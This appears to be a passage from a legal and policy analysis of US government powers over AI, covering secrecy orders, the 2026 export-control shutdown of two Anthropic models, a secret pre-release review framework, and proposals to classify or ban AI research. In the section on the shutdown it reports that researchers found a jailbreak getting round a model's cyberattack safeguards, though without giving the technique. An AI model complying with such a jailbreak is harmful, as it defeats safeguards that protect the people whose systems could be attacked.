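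A case from four years later shows the proposal's weakness. In 2005, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control, a federal agency, recreated the influenza virus that killed more than 50 million people in 1918. Vanzant's *Dangerous Minds* recounts that they published their results in *Science* and *Nature* after consulting a federal advisory board. A secrecy order could have held back the papers only if someone had filed a patent application on the virus. The government could have restrained its own scientists in other ways, but a private laboratory doing the same work could have published freely.

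Vanzant concluded that the Act works because inventors who want a patent must accept its conditions, while a scientist who only wants to publish gets no comparable benefit from the government. This is the main obstacle to Parrett's proposal, and it is larger for AI because AI companies need patents less.

Gorman (2011), in *Patent Office as Biosecurity Gatekeeper*, proposed making more use of the same incentive by requiring amateur biologists to complete safety training, personnel screening and laboratory registration a year before they could apply for a patent. He expected that amateurs working for profit would usually want patents, but acknowledged that others in the movement opposed them. AI has a similar divide, since a developer who gives a model away may have no interest in a patent and would then lose nothing by ignoring such a rule.

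### The license to file abroad

The foreign filing license requirement in section 184 covers more inventions than secrecy orders do, because it applies to every invention made in the United States, whether or not an agency considers it dangerous. US law treats a foreign patent application as an export of the invention, according to IPWatchdog's *Export Control Issues in U.S. Patent Prosecution* (2024).

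*Technology Outpacing the Law* (Chen, 2005) describes how courts have read the rule strictly. The Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company argued that it had not needed a license for a scouring pad, which had no military use. The trial court replied that the government, not the applicant, decides whether an invention matters to national security. In other cases, courts held that details added after the first US application need their own license or six-month wait. An AI company that improves a training method after filing would therefore have to submit the improvements before including them in a foreign application.

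So if Alder applied for a patent only in Japan, it would still have to show its method to American officials first. But it could avoid the requirement by not seeking a patent anywhere. The license rule does not cover publishing a journal article or releasing model weights.

The rule also depends on where the invention was made. In *Sealectro v. L.V.C. Industries*, an American and a British inventor developed an electronic component together. The court held that they needed no license because they had first built a working version in Britain, even though they had made some versions in the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London, so some of its methods may fall outside section 184 for the same reason, although Britain has its own restrictions on filing abroad. It is less clear where an invention is made when researchers in London first run a training method on computers in Iowa.

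Chen argued that internet publishing had made the Act antiquated and unfair to American inventors. That criticism fits the license rule well. Unless export law forbids it, Alder can post its training method online, but it needs the Patent Office's permission to describe the same method in a Canadian patent application.

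## Other powers the US government has over privately built AI

The government also has powers over AI that do not depend on a patent application. In June 2026 it used export law against two Anthropic models, which led the company to switch them off worldwide, and it got OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. These steps controlled who could use a model and when, but neither company was forbidden to publish research on how its models work. A secrecy order could forbid that. Classification can too, but only for work with a government connection.

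### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, blocks requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

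Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with senior officials on Thursday, June 11.

At 1 p.m. the next day, officials told Anthropic to withdraw the models within 90 minutes, citing a national security threat but giving no details. This account comes from an unnamed source in an Axios report, which Daily Sabah summarizes in *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). The formal directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Some accounts confuse it with the earlier demand and say it allowed 90 minutes.

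Lutnick's letter required a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He threatened civil and criminal penalties. Willful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, ten times the maximum under the Invention Secrecy Act.

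The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Nolan reports that the government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written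 code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic's account is more specific than anything the administration said in public, although the company had an obvious interest in the result.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and on July 1 Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5, which had been unavailable for nineteen days. Rasser counts eighteen days in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), stopping when the controls ended.

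By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The company also promised the government early access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

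### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a license without first making a public rule. Under the department's export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export").

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises several doubts about the directive. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered foreign nationals from every country. He also cited a law on interim controls for emerging technology. The larger problem is that Fable users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights, design or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service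 outside its rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

The government could reply that a model's answers also give away the technology, because a foreign company can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, a process called distillation. But the deemed export rule does not cover compiled software, even though engineers can work backward from it to something like its source code.

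Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible but thinks its application depends on what the government was trying to control. Export law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. A control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not its customers. Some answers, such as working attack code, might also be controlled information. Just Security makes a similar argument about missile guidance software and radar designs. On that theory, the government could demand that a company block dangerous answers, but it could justify blocking the whole model only if the safeguards did not work, and whether they worked was in dispute.

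Rozenshtein also notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access by foreigners, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. The directive therefore probably went too far by covering ordinary users, though the government would have a good argument for controlling the weights.

An affected company has few ways to contest such a letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules give it 45 days to appeal to the bureau's head, an under secretary in the Commerce Department. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it, and the under secretary's decision is final. Lutnick signed the letter himself, so an appeal would have gone to his subordinate. An inventor under a secrecy order also appeals within the Commerce Department, but usually not to the agency that wanted the order.

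Court review is limited too. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export control decisions from the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. A company could probably still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but the government may show the judge classified evidence that the company cannot see.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026), after its Canadian staff had lost access (Mondaq, 2026). Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). As with several secrecy orders that inventors fought, the restriction ended before a court could rule on it.

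### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the directive, on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of powerful models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold the government sets. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify.

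A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The public release may come later. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

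The order rests on the President's authority to direct federal agencies, which does not by itself bind private companies. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody rights they can enforce in court. It affects when companies that volunteer can release their models. Its nondisclosure terms seem intended to protect the developer's secrets while officials have the model, rather than to silence the developer.

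The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

Agencies had until August 1 to work out the details. On August 3 an official said the framework was final, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin's (2026) *The White House says its AI framework is done* reports that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House declined to publish it, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders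 therefore cannot tell whether the framework includes a way to contest a decision.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how a voluntary system can work. According to Mondaq, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release, starting with a small group of approved organizations. OpenAI did so on June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The restricted release lasted two weeks (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*).

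No formal order to OpenAI is publicly known, so there was nothing to appeal. In De Mooy's view, this informal process has no legal basis and rests only on government pressure and the companies' judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier had made clear what resisting could do to a company. Axios reported that OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable.

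Nolan reports that an administration official also told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. That is hard to reconcile with an executive order that disclaims mandatory preclearance, unless the government intends to rely on export law.

The administration has since returned to voluntary commitments. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a December 3 meeting with officials, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the reported commitments restricts what the companies may publish. At the meeting, officials repeated their view that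 recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat," so they apparently see no urgent need to suppress that work.

### Classification through contracts and clearances

Classification can forbid disclosure outright, but Executive Order 13526 limits it to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Alder, the hypothetical AI company, paid for its own training method, so officials cannot classify the method.

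A defense contract would change that for part of Alder's work. Suppose the Air Force pays the company to adapt its model to find targets, using classified images. The contract would specify what is classified, and staff on the project would need to hold security clearances and sign nondisclosure agreements. The adapted weights would probably be classified, because Alder produced them for the government from classified data. Alder could still publish its original model and training method.

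Deciding what to do with lessons from the project would be harder. If Alder's engineers find a better way to train models while working with the classified images, they may not be able to use it in a commercial product without revealing something about the images. They could publish the same improvement if they had found it in their own research, so Alder would have to show where it came from.

Nondisclosure agreements can also restrict people who reveal no secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had not submitted it for review. The government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified.

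The tests under Executive Order 14409 are another way that information about a model can become classified. If the National Security Agency discovers that a model can break into a particular system, the finding is government information, and employees who learn of it through their clearances cannot publish it. The same finding belongs to the developer if it comes from the developer's own tests, so a company that holds both kinds of information will have to keep careful records of where each finding came from.

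More companies may soon have to do this. A presidential memorandum of June 5 directs agencies to make the best commercial models widely available to national security staff and to work with industry on protecting data centers. The government can also refuse to do business with a company, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but that doesn't require the company to keep anything secret.

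### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and fill them before other orders. The government could use it to demand access to a model or to a company's computing capacity. De Mooy mentions it as a way to force companies into the review.

The government can also use the Defense Production Act to make companies hand over information. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on it to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The confidentiality rule for such reports generally bars officials from publishing a company's confidential information, but it does not stop the company from publishing its own work.

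The Defense Production Act would be a weak basis for banning a model's release. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. A model does not become scarce when more people use it, although the computers that run it can. The government might therefore delay a release by reserving a company's computers for defense work, but the company could still publish its methods. The Act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

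### Comparison with a secrecy order

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Compensation | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | Patent application that an agency considers harmful to disclose | Defense agency; the Commissioner must follow its request | One year, renewable without limit | Yes, if the invention is patentable | Appeal to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Export control letter | Planned export, or release to a foreign national | Commerce Department | Until further notice | None | Appeal within the department; limited court review |
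| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Developer volunteers a model | NSA director | Up to 30 days | None | None known |
| Classification | Government owns or controls the information, or it was produced by or for the government | Authorized official | Usually up to 25 years | Contract price only | Challenge by a cleared holder, within the executive branch |
| Defense Production Act order | Government need related to national defense | President or an agency acting for him | Usually the length of the contract | Contract price | Request to the agency for an adjustment |

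### Whether the review should be secret

The best reason to keep the government's tests secret is that publishing them could show foreign intelligence services which weaknesses American agencies know how to exploit, and could let developers train a model to pass without making it safer. A Semafor columnist adds that an early look at new models could help the government with cyberattack and defense, work it would want to keep private anyway. But he also thinks the government has little to hide yet because private companies know far more about AI safety, which weakens the case for secrecy for now.

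De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but argues that the government should publish rules telling developers which abilities trigger a review, how long it can last and how to contest the outcome. Her best evidence is export control, where for decades the government published thresholds such as the length of encryption keys, so companies knew when the rules applied, while keeping its methods of assessing the technology classified.

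Such a threshold is harder to write for AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. De Mooy herself points out that the usual substitute, a limit on computing power, misses later training that makes a model more capable. A public threshold would therefore have to be rough. But publishing a time limit or an appeal procedure would reveal nothing about the tests, so protecting the tests does not explain why the government has withheld those rules.

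Critics also argue that secrecy favors large companies, the main claim of Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). She reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the framework's preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published. The effect on smaller developers depends partly on which models the review covers. Semafor cites a Politico report that the review would apply only to top-tier American products and exempt cheaper software. If so, most small developers would avoid the delay.

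Small firms could still be at a disadvantage as customers. De Mooy writes that roughly 100 organizations had access to restricted models in August, with no published criteria for choosing the organizations. A small security company could not tell how to qualify, while a larger competitor on the list could already be using a restricted model to find flaws in its clients' software.

Rasser objects that the government uses "blunt tools" because it has no standard process for evaluating models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to establish that power with clear and fair procedures.

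### The limit set by open weights

All these powers work best before a developer publishes a model's weights. After that, anyone can copy the weights and run the model without the developer's help. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at the right "chokepoints". Advanced chips are one candidate, since people still need them to run large models.

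The government is more likely to succeed if it acts before publication. A letter like Lutnick's could require an American developer to get a license before posting its weights. The government would then not have to argue that answering questions is an export. The Biden administration's last export rules on AI would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded them in May 2025. Requiring a license to publish weights would also raise the free speech question that the encryption cases of the 1990s left unsettled.

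The letter could not stop a developer in another country from publishing its own model, and the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic found that other models could reproduce the reported results, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Switching off Fable 5 therefore did not keep that ability from anyone who wanted it.

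It did deny people whatever Fable 5 could do better than the available alternatives. Chinese open-weight models trail the best American ones by some months, so restricting an American model may delay access to its abilities by about that long. A delay can be useful if defenders use the time to fix their software, as the partners with early access to Mythos 5 were supposed to do.

Six days after the directive, four members of the House asked Lutnick in a letter whether open-weight models had the same ability and whether he had tested every model against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). If officials restrict only the model they have heard complaints about, they may give up its benefits without reducing the danger.

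The shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to avoid American models. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to keep control of their own systems.

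## Proposals to classify AI research by statute

Export controls, contracts and voluntary reviews affect who can use an AI model, but they give the government no clear way to stop a company or a professor from publishing a new training method. A secrecy order could do that only if someone applied for a patent on the method. The most detailed proposals to give the government that power come from researchers who want governments to constrain or halt advanced AI development. They base their proposals on the secrecy law for nuclear weapons.

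Mark and Scher set out the legal case in September 2025 and examined two policies. Under approval regulation, a developer would need a government license to train a powerful model, publish its weights or sell access to it, much as an aircraft maker needs certification. Under research classification, federal agencies could declare some kinds of AI research secret, even wholly private work, and scientists could publish only what the government had declassified. Mark and Scher call both policies sound but do not specifically endorse giving them priority. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers have proposed a halt that could last decades. Mark does not take that position in their joint paper.

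### Why it would take an act of Congress

Mark and Scher find no statute that clearly lets an agency classify private AI research or restrict the release of model weights. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency regulates a question of major economic or political significance. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher expect courts to treat AI regulation as a major question. They also rely on *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

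Their point about weights looks weaker since the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive against Anthropic, because export law fits weights better than it fits customers' access to a model. Their point about research holds up better, and a simpler argument supports it. Only Congress can create a federal crime, and the president's classification rules do not bind people who have no connection with the government.

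Even with a new statute, ordinary rulemaking might be too slow. Mark and Scher calculate that a significant rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 in public comment and 90 in a second review, or eight months in all. Clearance to collect the same information from ten or more companies can take more than 200 days. They want Congress to exempt the new agency from these steps. The agency could then keep up with the technology, but scientists would lose the chance to object to publication rules before the rules took effect.

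The Atomic Energy Act appeals to Mark and Scher because its Restricted Data category includes private and academic work. They don't settle whether AI research should be secret automatically or only after an agency classifies it. Automatic secrecy would cover a paper from the moment its author wrote it, but thousands of researchers would have to guess whether the law applied to them. Classifying each paper would give them notice, but the agency would have to find a paper before its author published it.

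Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy has worked, since countries have used nuclear weapons in war only twice and no terrorist group is publicly known to have one. This is weak evidence, because both uses came in 1945, a year before Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act. The difficulty of getting enriched uranium or plutonium also probably does more than secrecy to explain why terrorists don't have nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher are more cautious about enforcement. They note that prosecutors rarely bring cases over Restricted Data, partly because a trial could reveal more secrets, and that the 2023 leak of Top Secret documents on the chat service Discord showed how easily information now spreads.

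### Whether algorithms and weights are speech

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run models, but not the weights. People write algorithms in readable programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and learn them in graduate courses, but they don't read weights to learn what another person thinks. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine executes, and say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in Bernstein's encryption case.

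They are probably right about algorithms, since the Sixth Circuit has also held that the First Amendment protects source code. Their argument about weights is plausible but has less support. The Ninth Circuit panel left object code undecided, and the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that code can be both functional and expressive. Researchers share weights to study how a model works, so a judge might find some expression in them. That would not prevent all regulation, because the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

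Weights are the easiest part of AI to restrict, but restricting only weights would leave the research public. Classifying the research would require restricting algorithms, which have the strongest claim to protection.

Mark and Scher suggest that courts may give commercial research less protection than academic research. But the weaker protection for commercial speech mainly concerns advertising and offers to sell, and a technical paper by a company's scientists is neither. The largest companies keep many of their best methods secret, so a ban on publication would most affect universities and companies that choose to publish. University researchers have an especially strong free speech claim.

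Mark and Scher argue that enforcing classification would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They say that labeling research as classified does not itself create a restraint, because in the Pentagon Papers case the restraint began only when the government went to court. That reasoning fits a newspaper that receives a leaked government document, but a scientist who must wait for officials to declassify her own paper is already under a licensing system. *Freedman* would entitle her to a prompt court decision.

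Congress could try to avoid this by punishing publication afterward as a crime. In 1981 the Justice Department thought that such a law on technical information could cover more conduct than a licensing scheme. But the law would still restrict speech based on its subject, so a court would probably ask whether it served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. The law would also need to define the banned information clearly enough for scientists to follow.

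The lack of evidence of harm is a bigger obstacle. In 1979 the government could point to existing hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher concede that AI has not yet demonstrated comparable destruction and may not have by the time the Supreme Court considers the question. Since they wrote, AI models have found exploitable flaws in widely used software, so officials now have better evidence that models could do harm. That evidence is weaker support for restricting a paper on training methods, because someone would have to use the method to build a model and then misuse the model. The case for secrecy would be much stronger for working instructions for attacking a system in use, but these are a small part of AI research.

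Mark and Scher support approval regulation by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the 2010 decision that upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. However, the Court stressed that people could still speak independently of those groups, and a ban on publishing research would forbid independent speech. The case therefore supports licensing AI models more strongly than classifying papers.

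### A draft treaty to stop the research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting some AI research, not just keeping it secret. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop AI from becoming much smarter than people. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than some existing models used, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². It would also restrict research that materially advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, including work on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Countries would have to prevent anyone from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Applied work, such as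 medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

Scher and his coauthors cite the Invention Secrecy Act and the born secret rule for nuclear information as precedents. The Act punishes disclosure, not use, so they overstate it when they write that it can stop inventors from using their own inventions. Neither law is a precedent for banning research itself, because both let work continue among people allowed to know about it. The draft agreement would bar a company from pursuing a prohibited method even if it told nobody.

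The argument for restricting research starts from the fact that better algorithms can replace computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years and 10²² in a little over eight. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in about a week. A government that controlled only large computing facilities would therefore gradually lose control over AI development. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of average progress.

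The Chinese company DeepSeek offers some support for this argument. Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's adviser on AI, said in a March 2025 podcast episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, that DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, showed strong progress in making AI systems more efficient. He said that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were doing the same kind of work. Such gains are the strongest reason to want secrecy for AI research, because a rival who learns a better method can do more with the chips it already has.

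Buchanan also said that a lack of computing power still constrained DeepSeek, so a government could slow a rival by controlling chips even if the rival had good methods. Secrecy would limit the spread of methods between developers, but the companies that discovered them could still use them to build more capable models. Anyone mainly worried about the models themselves needs a limit on development, which is why the institute's researchers propose a ban.

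Such a ban would require extensive monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, automated checks of companies' code, lie detectors and review of papers before publication. Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents for that review. He guesses that a credible ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem. They would matter even more if AI systems became able to do most of the research, because a hidden project would then need chips but few human experts.

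### What Andreessen said officials told him

Some evidence suggests that the idea of classifying AI has also come up inside the government. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, met Biden administration officials in May 2024 with his business partner, Ben Horowitz. That December he described the meetings to the journalist Bari Weiss in The Free Press podcast *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said he had argued that the government could not restrict the mathematics behind AI because it was already public. According to him, officials replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to this mathematics if it decided it had to.

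He gave the *New York Times* a similar account in January 2025. In the passage Mind Matters quotes, the official talks about classifying "math or A.I." if necessary. Horowitz gave a narrower version when AWG (2026) asked him about it in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. He said he had told an official that restricting models would amount to outlawing some mathematics, and that the official answered, "Yes, we can do that," and cited nuclear physics in the 1940s.

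Horowitz's account makes it more likely that the exchange took place, though he shares Andreessen's business interests and was speaking nearly two years later. But both men describe an official claiming a power the government might use, not a plan to use it. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), it was not known whom Andreessen had met or how others present would remember the meetings.

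No former official seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the remark about classification. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Buchanan, the former Biden adviser, responded to a different claim by Andreessen, that officials intended to confine AI to two or three large companies. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and pointed to the administration's record of supporting competition. He also said the administration's 2024 review had not yet found evidence to justify restricting open weights, which fits poorly with a plan to classify the underlying mathematics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also disputed the claim about a few companies, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen’s description of AI meetings with Biden administration*.

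The historical claim is also exaggerated. Scientists had openly published the basic physics of the atomic bomb before the war, and the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons, material and energy, but not most of physics. Horowitz wondered whether classification had held back fundamental physics, but admitted he did not know what the government had withheld.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

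A person who knows how a nuclear weapon works still cannot build one without enriched uranium or plutonium. Training a leading AI model also requires thousands of scarce, specialized chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in them. But finding a better training method can take far fewer chips. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in which about half needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

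The draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, so someone willing to break the research ban could do much of this work with legally owned equipment. Large facilities would still matter, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale. The comparison with nuclear material therefore works well for training large models but poorly for the research that a secrecy law would cover.

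The number of people who would have to keep the secrets depends on how widely the law reaches. Scher and colleagues give these rough figures:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People thought critical to developing the leading models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | 1 million |
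| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

A government could plausibly track the first two groups. But nuclear weapons experts mostly worked for the government or its contractors and had agreed to secrecy, while AI experts mostly work for private companies and universities in many countries. Even a small community can be hard to control, as the NSA found in the 1970s with a few dozen cryptography researchers.

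Defining what is secret would also be harder for AI. The Atomic Energy Act names physical things, such as weapons and nuclear material, so a scientist usually knows whether her work concerns them. The test in the draft agreement is instead whether research would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose systems, which often becomes clear only later. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a way to translate between languages, and a reviewer at the time might well have approved the paper as applied research. Scher and his coauthors would address this by giving a permanent body the power to revise the definitions. That would make the rules more flexible but make it harder for scientists to know what the law forbids. In his verification paper, Scher leaves it to others to decide what to prohibit.

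Outsiders are also likely to rediscover AI methods, since the basic knowledge is public and experiments are cheap. Nuclear secrecy did not prevent rediscovery, as four other countries had hydrogen bombs by 1979, but each needed a large state program. AI secrets are also easier to leak than nuclear ones. Scher describes them as often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure, so an engineer who changes jobs could remember one and use it at her new employer.

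The greatest weakness of an American secrecy law is probably that it could not classify the work of foreign developers. Chinese companies train strong models and publish many of their methods, and Buchanan said that White House officials had read DeepSeek's papers. A statute might also keep American scientists from openly building on that work. Scher and his coauthors estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is why they want a treaty. Under a secrecy law, American companies could continue their own research. But the leading ones already withhold many of their best methods, so the law would deny foreign rivals relatively little that they can now read.

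### The cost to outside safety research

AI safety researchers outside the large companies depend heavily on published methods and open weights, because they cannot inspect most commercial models. The draft agreement would allow safety work that does not make models more capable, but safety work and capability work are hard to separate. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments to steer a model's behavior. It later became central to making chatbots useful, and the draft would probably have restricted it as an improvement in training general-purpose systems.

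Scher warns that governments could misuse his verification methods to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could damage permitted research by writing or applying the rules badly. Review before publication carries the same risks. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers did little harm, but its reviewers handled a small field they understood. Reviewers of AI research would face far more papers on many more subjects, and delays would matter more because the field changes within months.

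Secrecy would also make companies' claims about safety harder to check. An outside researcher who found that a new training method made models more deceptive would normally publish the method so that others could repeat the test. If the method were classified, she could warn people but not show them why. Like Howard Morland in the *Progressive* case, a safety researcher without a security clearance might be unable to see the government's evidence about her own article. A clearance would give her access, but she would have to accept limits on what she could publish.

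These costs matter even to supporters of a halt. Scher and his coauthors suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problem of keeping AI systems under human control. That record depends partly on independent scientists testing and criticizing each other's results. Congress could exempt safety research from a secrecy law, but officials would then have to decide which papers qualified, and a developer could present a more powerful training method as safety work.
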